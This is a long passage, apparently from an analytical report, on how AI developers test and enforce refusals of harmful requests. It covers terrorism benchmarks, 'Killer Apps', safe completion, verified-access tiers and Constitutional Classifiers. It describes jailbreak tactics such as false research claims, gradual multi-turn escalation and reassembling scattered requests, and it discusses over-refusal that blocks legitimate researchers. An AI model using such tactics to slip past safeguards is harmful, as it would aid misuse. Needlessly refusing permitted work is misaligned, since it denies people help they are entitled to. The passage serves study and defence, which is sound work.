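The models complied 17 per cent of the time when users stated a harmful purpose, and 42 per cent of the time when users asked the same technical questions but claimed to be doing research. This is an example of competing objectives, because the claim turns a request that the model should refuse into one that it would normally help with. Developers may have intended some of this difference, since their policies let models discuss violence with people who have legitimate reasons to ask. But only the stated reason changed, and any hostile user can make the same claim.

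The models refused questions on some subjects much more often than on others. They refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (how a group avoids discovery), planning with AI agents and autonomous operations.

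Tech Against Terrorism concludes that developers should extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats. That is a reasonable reading, and it fits mismatched generalisation, since explosives are an obvious thing to include in training examples. But it is also harder to decide when to refuse questions about operational security, because a journalist protecting a source and a terrorist cell hiding from the police may ask the same question about phones. Every question in the benchmark is harmful, so a model that refused everything would score highest, and the results can't measure how many such journalists a stricter model would turn away.

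Developers' documents don't show how well their training covers these subjects. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026), a research network, compared several system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. According to GNET, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a red-teaming scenario, and Google's for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so a reader can't tell whether the tests included questions about hiding from the police or only requests for propaganda.

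### Comparing the answers with a web search

A model that complies may still give a useless answer, so Tech Against Terrorism also graded uplift, meaning how much the answer added to what a competent person could find online in a comparable time. An automated system established that baseline by running equivalent web searches for each question. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, the researchers considered accuracy important too, because a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

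By this measure, about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a search would easily find. On weapons of mass destruction and explosives, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine produced at least one that was both accurate and detailed enough to act on.

This comparison partly answers the search-engine objection, because the models sometimes supplied more, or better organised, information than a search would have done in the same time. It does not show that anyone could have used the information to complete a task, which Hong and colleagues tested with novices in a laboratory. The counts of 15 and nine also depend on how many questions the researchers asked. A model that gives such an answer only once in a hundred questions has about a 60 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 90. The counts therefore show how widespread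 the failure is among models, but give little indication of how often it occurs in any one of them.

### What the benchmark's figures can support

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results deliberately conservative and says the real risk is higher. The researchers asked their questions in English, one at a time, and did not try again after a refusal, whereas Boko Haram's trained users kept trying. A persistent user should be able to get at least as much from any of these 27 models as the test did, and probably a good deal more.

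The figures could overstate how much harmful help people actually get from AI. The average gives each model a similar weight, regardless of how many people use it. It also includes two models that third parties had modified to remove refusals, which raises overall compliance by a few percentage points. Providers may also catch hostile users through account monitoring, which a test of single answers doesn't measure.

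The averages are especially uninformative about the best-protected hosted services because only four of the models were hosted. If every model answered the same number of questions, those four supplied about 15 per cent of the responses. The overall refusal rate would then be 57 per cent whether the hosted models refused everything and the open-weight models refused half, or the hosted models refused a quarter and the open-weight models refused 63 per cent.

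Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax's model close behind. The two models with their refusals removed ranked lowest, and two models from the French company Mistral ranked just above them. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or hosted did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. That is true of the models' answers to these questions, but a hostile user can alter Falcon3's files and not Claude's.

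Small differences in the ranking also mean little, so the benchmark is weak evidence about whether, say, the second-ranked model is safer than the fifth. With about 90 responses per model, a measured refusal rate of 57 per cent has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Each model would have only three or four responses for each of the 26 kinds of misuse. The benchmark is still good evidence that refusals are uneven across subjects and depend heavily on the stated purpose, because those findings rest on many models together.

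### "Killer Apps"

Four months earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had tested consumer chatbots in an investigation with the broadcaster CNN. It published the results as "Killer Apps" on 11 March 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of places of worship. They collected 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot.

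Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that eight of the ten chatbots tested would help plan such attacks. Perplexity helped with targets and weapons in every test, and Meta AI in 97 per cent of them. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

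Claude had the best result, but it refused to give actionable help in only 49 of its 72 responses, or 68 per cent, according to Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence*. It discouraged violence in 76 per cent of responses, or about 55. If both figures cover the same 72 responses, Claude discouraged violence at least six times without refusing, so discouragement, like the warnings in hedged compliance, did not always mean that it withheld help.

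"Killer Apps" and the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark both found that most systems give help they should refuse and that Claude did comparatively well. Their percentages are hard to compare because they tested different kinds of systems in different ways. The benchmark mostly put isolated questions to open-weight models. "Killer Apps" tested finished consumer products, in which filters and other safeguards may also affect the answer, and its testers posed as teenagers and led up to their questions with earlier messages.

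In one case, the user had asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings in Europe and a map of a particular school. He then asked where in the same city he could buy knives. Claude declined and referred to the pattern of his questions. It could not have inferred his intent from the last question alone, because cooks and anglers buy knives too.

This also explains why refusal rates in "Killer Apps" could be so low despite users' strong signs of violent intent. Many of the requests were for ordinary facts, and a model that responds mainly to the latest message will supply them. A map or a list of shops adds little to what a user could find with a web search. The results are therefore a better measure of whether chatbots detect danger than of how much they helped anyone cause harm.

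The grading seems to have been careful. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, which presents a newer benchmark for such conversations, cites lessons from the expert validation and human annotation in "Killer Apps". After the report appeared, Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, and Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with better safety features. These improvements could change the percentages considerably. It would take another test of the same kind to show whether they also help a model connect a harmless question with the ones before it.

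### What single questions miss

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains how the company thinks developers should test for harmful behaviour. It argues that claims about which model is safer are only as sound as the tests behind them. Several of its recommendations concern the difference between refusing one question and behaving well throughout a conversation.

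Anthropic warned that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that a model may handle the first message well but respond inappropriately by the fifth. Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user preparing a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems kind or at least harmless, but together they amount to looking for vulnerable people to defraud.

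A fixed list of questions can't reproduce a conversation with a real scammer, who would choose each question after reading the last answer. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, so the conversation can vary between runs. If the tested model gives an inappropriate answer at any point, it fails the whole conversation.

That rule matches how a hostile user benefits, since he needs only one useful answer and can ignore the refusals. But it also makes longer conversations fail more often, even if the model does not get worse as they go on. Suppose a model answers wrongly 2 per cent of the time, independently at each turn. It will fail 2 per cent of one-turn conversations and about 13 per cent of seven-turn conversations (1 − 0.98⁷). A failure rate of 13 per cent at seven turns would therefore be no evidence that gradual persuasion worked,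 though a rate of 40 per cent would be some evidence.

Researchers can separate these effects by testing conversations of several lengths. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for companion chatbots, uses 1,300 separate conversations at each length of one, three, five and seven turns. One model plays the user and pressures the model under test, which receives only its character and the conversation, so no instructions reveal what is being tested. If failures rise faster with length than the one-turn rate would predict, the conversation itself is probably weakening the model's refusals.

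Single-prompt tests can also rank models in the wrong order. Cisco tested 15 hosted models and found that their ranking changed when an attacker could adapt over several turns. A customer who chose a model by its single-prompt refusal rate might therefore pick the one that gives way soonest to a patient user.

Developers can already report more than one number. A system card Anthropic published in early 2026 gives separate results for single-turn tests, ambiguous contexts and multi-turn tests, and it splits the single-turn results between requests that break the policy and harmless ones. The multi-turn results are the most relevant to someone worried about an organised group.

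Anthropic also objects that a refusal is sometimes the wrong answer. A person who is thinking of suicide may need a sympathetic reply and directions to human help, but a model that declined to talk would get full marks on a test that rewards refusals. The same problem arises with dual-use questions in biology and computer security, where Anthropic thinks a good answer usually helps with the legitimate part and leaves out operational details. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

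A single score for how a model handles both harmful and harmless requests can hide a bad result. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* uses the F1 score, which here is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of its refusals that are justified. A model that refuses everything is useless, but on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests it scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 50 per cent on the second, which gives it a respectable-looking F1 score of 0.67 out of 1.

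All these tests produce thousands of answers, which developers mostly grade with another model. Anthropic warns that such graders may miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from the same company. A grader may also mark an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though the answer complies with a harmful request. Anthropic recommends comparing the grader's verdicts with those of human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty of the results.

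The two refusal detectors in *AfriGuard* gave different refusal rates for the same models. Human reviewers agreed with more than 87 per cent of the labels they checked from a model used in that project. That is good agreement for many purposes, but a grader that is wrong about one answer in eight can easily create or conceal a difference of a few percentage points between two models. A developer that changed its grader between releases could report a safer model when only the grading had changed.

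## Telling hostile users from legitimate ones

When hostile and legitimate users send the same dual-use request, better refusal training cannot help a model tell them apart. A developer that knows nothing else about these users must give them all the same response, and the best response depends on how many of them are hostile and how much harm an answer would do.

### When an answer is worth giving

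Suppose a share *q* of the people who send a particular request are hostile. An answer brings a benefit *B* to each legitimate user and does added harm *H* through each hostile one. The average value of answering is (1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*, and the value of refusing is zero, so answering pays only when

*q* < *B*/(*B* + *H*)

*H* is an average over hostile users, many of whom will never carry out an attack. It also includes only uplift, so when *H* is close to zero, the developer can let the model answer even if many of the people asking intend harm.

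If *B* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. When two in every thousand people asking are hostile, the developer should refuse, even though 998 of them are legitimate. If *H* is 1,000,000, the threshold drops to about one in a million. The developer should then refuse even when only one user in 100,000 is hostile and the other 99,999 are legitimate. So in severe domains, refusing mostly legitimate users doesn't show that the developer made a mistake.

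*H* can plausibly be a million times *B*. Suppose an answer is worth $1 to a legitimate user, and giving it to a hostile one raises the chance of a $1 billion loss, OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, by one in a thousand. Then *B* is $1 and *H* is $1 million.

*q* is the hardest number to estimate because a provider can't count the hostile users it fails to catch. Near the threshold, a small error in the estimate reverses the decision. *B* also varies widely. An answer that helps an engineer fix a vulnerability in a hospital's network may be worth thousands of times more than one that satisfies somebody's curiosity, and refusing the engineer leaves the hospital open to attack.

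A developer can do better than refusing everyone if it can write an answer that keeps much of *B* and little of *H*. It can also try to sort users into groups with different values of *q*, and the easiest way is to ask them why they want to know.

### Why a stated purpose tells the developer little

A stated purpose is evidence only if hostile and legitimate users state it at different rates. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user is hostile after making a claim are the odds beforehand multiplied by

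share of hostile users who make the claim ÷ share of legitimate users who make it

Suppose half of legitimate users say they are doing research, but only one in twenty hostile users does. The claim then cuts the odds that a user is hostile to a tenth of what they were, and a model is right to give it weight. But hostile users soon discover that the claim gets answers, and once all of them make it, it doubles those odds instead. If all legitimate users learn to make it too, the claim is equally common in both groups and carries no information.

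Models still comply more often when users claim a legitimate purpose. In the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, compliance was 42 per cent with a research claim and 17 per cent with a stated harmful purpose. Boko Haram's trainers taught members to make such claims. A longer cover story or more professional vocabulary doesn't make the claim more reliable, since a chatbot can write both. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) likewise criticises systems that infer a user's situation from the chat, because an adversary can easily invent the information they rely on.

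An admission of harmful intent is much better evidence, because legitimate users rarely make one. OpenAI's policy therefore has the model refuse someone who says he wants to blow up a building, even if it would give anyone else the same general information. This doesn't stop users who have learned to hide their intent.

A user's claim helps distinguish hostile users from legitimate ones when making it burdens hostile users more. For example, showing a provider a passport takes an honest researcher a few minutes, but it links a hostile user's name to everything he asks afterwards.

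### Safe completion

OpenAI's safe completions, introduced with GPT-5, are meant to lower *H* without requiring any information about the user. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with refusal training using two requests to o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained that way. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, so a hostile user needed only to find the more innocent phrasing.

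The new training teaches the model to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions fully, gives general guidance without operational detail where the subject is restricted, and otherwise declines with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer a score of

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy earns nothing, however helpful it is, because its safety is zero. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it helps nobody. A general answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 and perfect safety earns 0.6, more than a fuller one with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5, which earns 0.45. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing someone to the relevant safety standards, so the model still has something to gain when it can't do what the user asked.

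OpenAI rewrote its policy to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to it. For example, the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves operate, but may not coach someone through a theft.

The researchers tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic, generating four answers to each and grading them with another model. GPT-5 gave safe answers to dual-use requests 9 percentage points more often than o3, and to malicious ones 10 points more often. These two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in that training. The smaller model trained with safe completion was safer than the other on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest, although it was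 slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity.

It also made unsafe answers less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risk, the graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers.

Under the decision rule, a milder answer is acceptable at a higher share of hostile users. For example, if a general answer keeps half the benefit of a full one and does a thousandth of the harm, then with *B* at 1 and *H* at 1,000,000, the highest acceptable share rises from one in a million to about one in 2,000.

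Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 requests without seeing OpenAI's policy, and they broadly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled pair, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent, with the rest ties. The helpfulness gain seems real and is larger than the safety gain. On malicious requests, however, the automated helpfulness score partly reflects how the rubric defines helpfulness, since it gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

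OpenAI ran these tests on its own method, and the reviewers were capable generalists who may not recognise a dangerous detail in virology. The requests also came from ordinary traffic, so the results provide little evidence about an organised group that keeps asking until it has enough partial answers to combine. Later researchers have still adopted the basic idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, keeps the refusal but makes the rest of the response an explanation with constructive alternatives.

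Safe completion serves students and curious readers well, but it helps vaccine researchers and network defenders much less because their work often depends on the details the model leaves out.

### Replacing claims with checks

Wybitul argues that providers should verify which users are legitimate professionals instead of guessing. The provider and outside experts would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what verification each one requires. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to all, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces restricted material, the system checks the user's credentials and releases the answer or shows the user which check is missing.

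A one-time identity check costs the provider less than $2 per user. Wybitul values it mainly because it deters misuse and leaves a record for investigators, but it can't show what the person intends. Certificates for the higher categories are better evidence of a legitimate need, since most people who hold one got it through their work.

Wybitul thinks verification is a strict improvement for requests that a provider now refuses, because legitimate users can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are. Safety need not suffer if the checks keep out nearly all hostile users. For requests that a provider now answers, verification inconveniences honest users but makes it harder to collect a forbidden answer through many innocent questions. He estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries,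 though biologists would face the check far more often than anyone else.

How strict the checks must be depends on *H*. Suppose one in 10,000 of the people who want a restricted answer is hostile, and verification stops 99 per cent of the hostile ones. If every legitimate user gets verified, about one verified user in a million is hostile, which is the threshold for an *H* of 1,000,000. If only a tenth of legitimate users complete verification, the share is one in 100,000, ten times too high. Tedious checks can therefore make the verified group more dangerous on average by driving away legitimate users. Close monitoring of verified users can compensate by limiting the harm a hostile user can do before being detected.

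### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

Both companies built their largest verification programmes for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak.

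Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, whose classifiers flag risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos has safeguards adjusted for those fields and is available only to vetted organisations and professionals. Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged, as iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* explains. Users flagged by mistake therefore still got a reply, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* admits security workers to three tiers, which also relax the safeguards on some of its other models.

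| Level | Who can apply | What the company requires | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity check and a physical security key for individuals; business check for organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and tighter login controls | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the strongest general ones |
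| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check and a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of a security record, background checks and controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government and proof of authority to test | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

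No access tier removes every restriction. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in all three of its tiers. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and bars customers from reselling access or building it into products for others.

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems review them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says this is because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that organisations whose data OpenAI does not retain generally have to set up "Private Safety Processing" to use its most specialised model through the API. By default, these organisations can connect to it only from approved internet addresses.

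Life scientists have had fewer ways to get access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and it concedes that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic's equivalent was invitation-only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites researchers to apply.

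### How a hostile user might still get in

Verified accounts are worth stealing, so OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to log in with a physical key whose credentials nobody can copy, and Anthropic is phasing out long-lived passwords for software. These measures are good defences against theft, but they do little to stop a verified user from renting out his account or passing on questions for a friend. Boko Haram's specialist units already passed on other fighters' questions, so a unit might need only one member or sympathiser with a clean record. The remaining defences against such a user are monitoring and his knowledge that the account is in his own name.

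Verification can also fail. In late 2026, OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again.

A front organisation could apply for the higher tiers, which individuals can't join. Anthropic asks a small testing firm without industry accreditation for a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. It prefers evidence it can check independently and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. A government's intelligence service could probably assemble all this, though a group of armed insurgents would struggle to. Under the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic addresses part of that risk by considering whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an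 organisation to share its access, and by taking more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

### Who is left out

Each of these requirements also excludes honest people. Independent researchers can reach only the lowest tier of either programme, however skilled they are. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and a defender in a poorer country may also struggle to afford the paid plan, the security key or the certificates. Wybitul acknowledges that some certificates are not available worldwide and suggests that providers review affected applicants by hand in the meantime. Manual review is slow, however, and Anthropic says high demand has already pushed Red Team applications past its two-week target.

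Providers may also need to know a user's nationality. In June 2026, the US government barred non-citizens from using Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone because it could not tell which users were citizens, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a broader objection, that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* answers that early, limited access gave the organisations that protect critical software time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar models. People outside that group benefit when someone repairs software they use, but this doesn't fix weaknesses in their own systems. The argument for limiting access to a small group is therefore strongest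 in the first months and gets weaker as comparable models spread.

Identity checks also let the provider see who asked what. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned business customers that safety monitoring and possible government visibility had become closely connected. Anthropic replies that it deletes retained data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise, and that a tamper-proof log records all human access to it. It is also introducing a system that keeps the monitoring data in storage the customer controls. These measures limit casual snooping and leaks, but they can't reassure someone whose main fear is a court order, so a journalist or dissident might reasonably prefer the weaker model.

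### How often legitimate users are refused

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest pairs questions that merely sound dangerous with unsafe ones that look similar. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page has results for 81 models on 450 prompts and lists the test as saturated, which suggests that it no longer separates the best models. The full OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page covers 26 models on a subset of them, using a program that detects refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases. This method will probably misjudge the partial answers that safe completion produces.

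Providers can also report how often their safeguards intervene in real use. Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers would trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Suppose they triggered in 4 per cent, and one session in 10,000 was hostile. Then at least 399 of every 400 sessions in which they triggered would have been legitimate, as we would expect from the decision rule.

An average across all sessions also doesn't show which users are interrupted most. If security professionals account for 1 per cent of sessions and the classifiers interrupt half of theirs, this adds only half a percentage point to the overall rate. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, developers of security software complained that a Claude model had become almost unusable because it blocked most of their requests. They could not apply for verification either, because Anthropic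 referred them to Cursor, which did not yet offer it. AppSec Santa (2026) describes another researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. Two anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they suggest that the harm to defenders depends heavily on how quickly they can get verified. Both companies warn that even approved users may meet refusals.

Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much safeguards hinder legitimate work in other fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so the loss across science as a whole is small. The same comparison isn't possible for cybersecurity and protein design, where the safeguards intervene most, because Anthropic published only the Mythos scores.

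In an announcement about its support for scientists, Anthropic said that Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development for the time being, which gave biologists reason to complain. IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by roughly 85 per cent. Either most of the earlier interventions had been avoidable or Anthropic decided to accept more risk, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

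### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index that measures refusals and helpfulness together. The index combines four public tests, one of them a version of OR-Bench, with a new test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

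The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't score well just by avoiding a subject. The company also tests each model under the conditions a motivated attacker would have. It accesses proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers. This comparison is fairer than one that assumes an attacker would leave optional safeguards on.

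The right weights depend on the share of requests that are hostile and the harm at stake. In the decision rule, refusing one more percentage point of harmful requests is worth *qH*, and answering one more point of harmless requests is worth (1 − *q*)*B*. Suppose an index gives the refusal rate on harmful requests twice the weight of the answer rate on harmless ones. If *B* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, that weighting is right when about 0.2 per cent of requests are hostile. If *H* is 1,000,000 and the hostile share is the same, the refusal rate should have about 2,000 times the weight. No single score can be right for both ordinary fraud and biological weapons, so a buyer should look at the two rates separately.

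Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its benchmark to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and left out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the grading more reliable, but a model could score well and still refuse to help a network defender who asks exactly the same question as an attacker.

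## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Refusal training and safe completion both rely on the main model to decide what to withhold, and jailbreaks work by influencing that decision. A classifier makes the decision separately. Developers don't train it to be helpful, so it lacks the competing objectives that jailbreaks exploit. They can also retrain it without changing the main model, but it can still miss kinds of requests that its training didn't cover.

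### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds such a classifier. The developer starts by writing a constitution, a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the blocked side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed side includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. The allowed side is needed to limit over-refusal, because without it a classifier could learn to block anything that mentions a dangerous chemical.

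Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples using a "helpful-only" model, which it has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. The model writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse.

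Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this material. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

If the threshold is 0.6 and the successive estimates are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, the system stops the answer at 0.7, regardless of the lower estimate that would have followed. Because the highest estimate decides the outcome, the researchers gradually shifted the training from each separate estimate to the highest one so far. A lower threshold would stop more harmful answers, and sooner, but would also interrupt more harmless ones.

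### The bug bounty and the automated test

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards gave.

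Sharma and colleagues estimate the effort at about 4,700 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,200 to 7,400. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard requiring about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant answered only six questions across all their reports. Many of the high-scoring answers were long and full of tangents, and the researchers think the automated grader overrated them.

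The test also exposed a programming error outside the classifiers. It let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Such errors are a good reason for testers to attack the whole product and not just its parts.

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell it as a chatbot. Anthropic then built a version aimed only at chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an automated test of this version with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

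Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance, though the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Compute use rose by 23.7 per cent. These are small increases relative to the fall in successful attacks. But an automated test with fixed prompts doesn't account for people who read a refusal and try something else.

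### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, partly because incentives were weaker until Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

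Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses. The point about the grader applies best to novices; Boko Haram's units, for example, included weapons specialists who could judge some answers for themselves.

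The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak in the earlier bug bounty, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap.

Whether he is right depends on how many answers the attacker needs. In a simplified calculation, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a process. If the chances are independent, the attacker would get all the answers for a ten-step process only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰), but would get a single answer 60 per cent of the time. Resistance to universal jailbreaks is therefore a sensible goal for biological or chemical weapons, which take many difficult steps, but it is a poor guide to protection against someone with one question about a bomb that failed to go off.

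### Judging the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported that the earlier design was vulnerable to two general kinds of attack. One scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble. The other made the model word its answer so that it seemed harmless when read without the request. Both exploited the fact that neither classifier had the full conversation.

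Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 49 and 32.3 per cent under two of these attacks. The researchers found the difference between the two attacks worrying, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the model's accuracy less.

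Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then checks the request and answer together as the model writes. Testers found fewer serious weaknesses, but the system needed 50% more computing power. The researchers reduced this with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computing power checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not interrupt the user, so the first classifier can be oversensitive.

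In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. The pair therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second, better classifier on everything. More efficient software and newer models saved a good deal more.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The final system replaced the classifier that needed little computation with a linear probe, which needs even less. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no work. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and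 colleagues calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that reacted to single words would be unusable, because one odd token could cut off a harmless answer, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also gave most weight to the places where its scores for harm were highest. A harmful answer often begins harmlessly, and without this weighting the probe would have learned to flag that beginning too.

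The probe was about as good at catching recorded jailbreaks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Averaging the two worked better than either alone, and better than averaging two separate classifiers, because the probe and a classifier shared fewer mistakes than two classifiers did. This is one of the few cases where a developer has measured how much two layers' misses overlap. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which is one reason to have a second stage.

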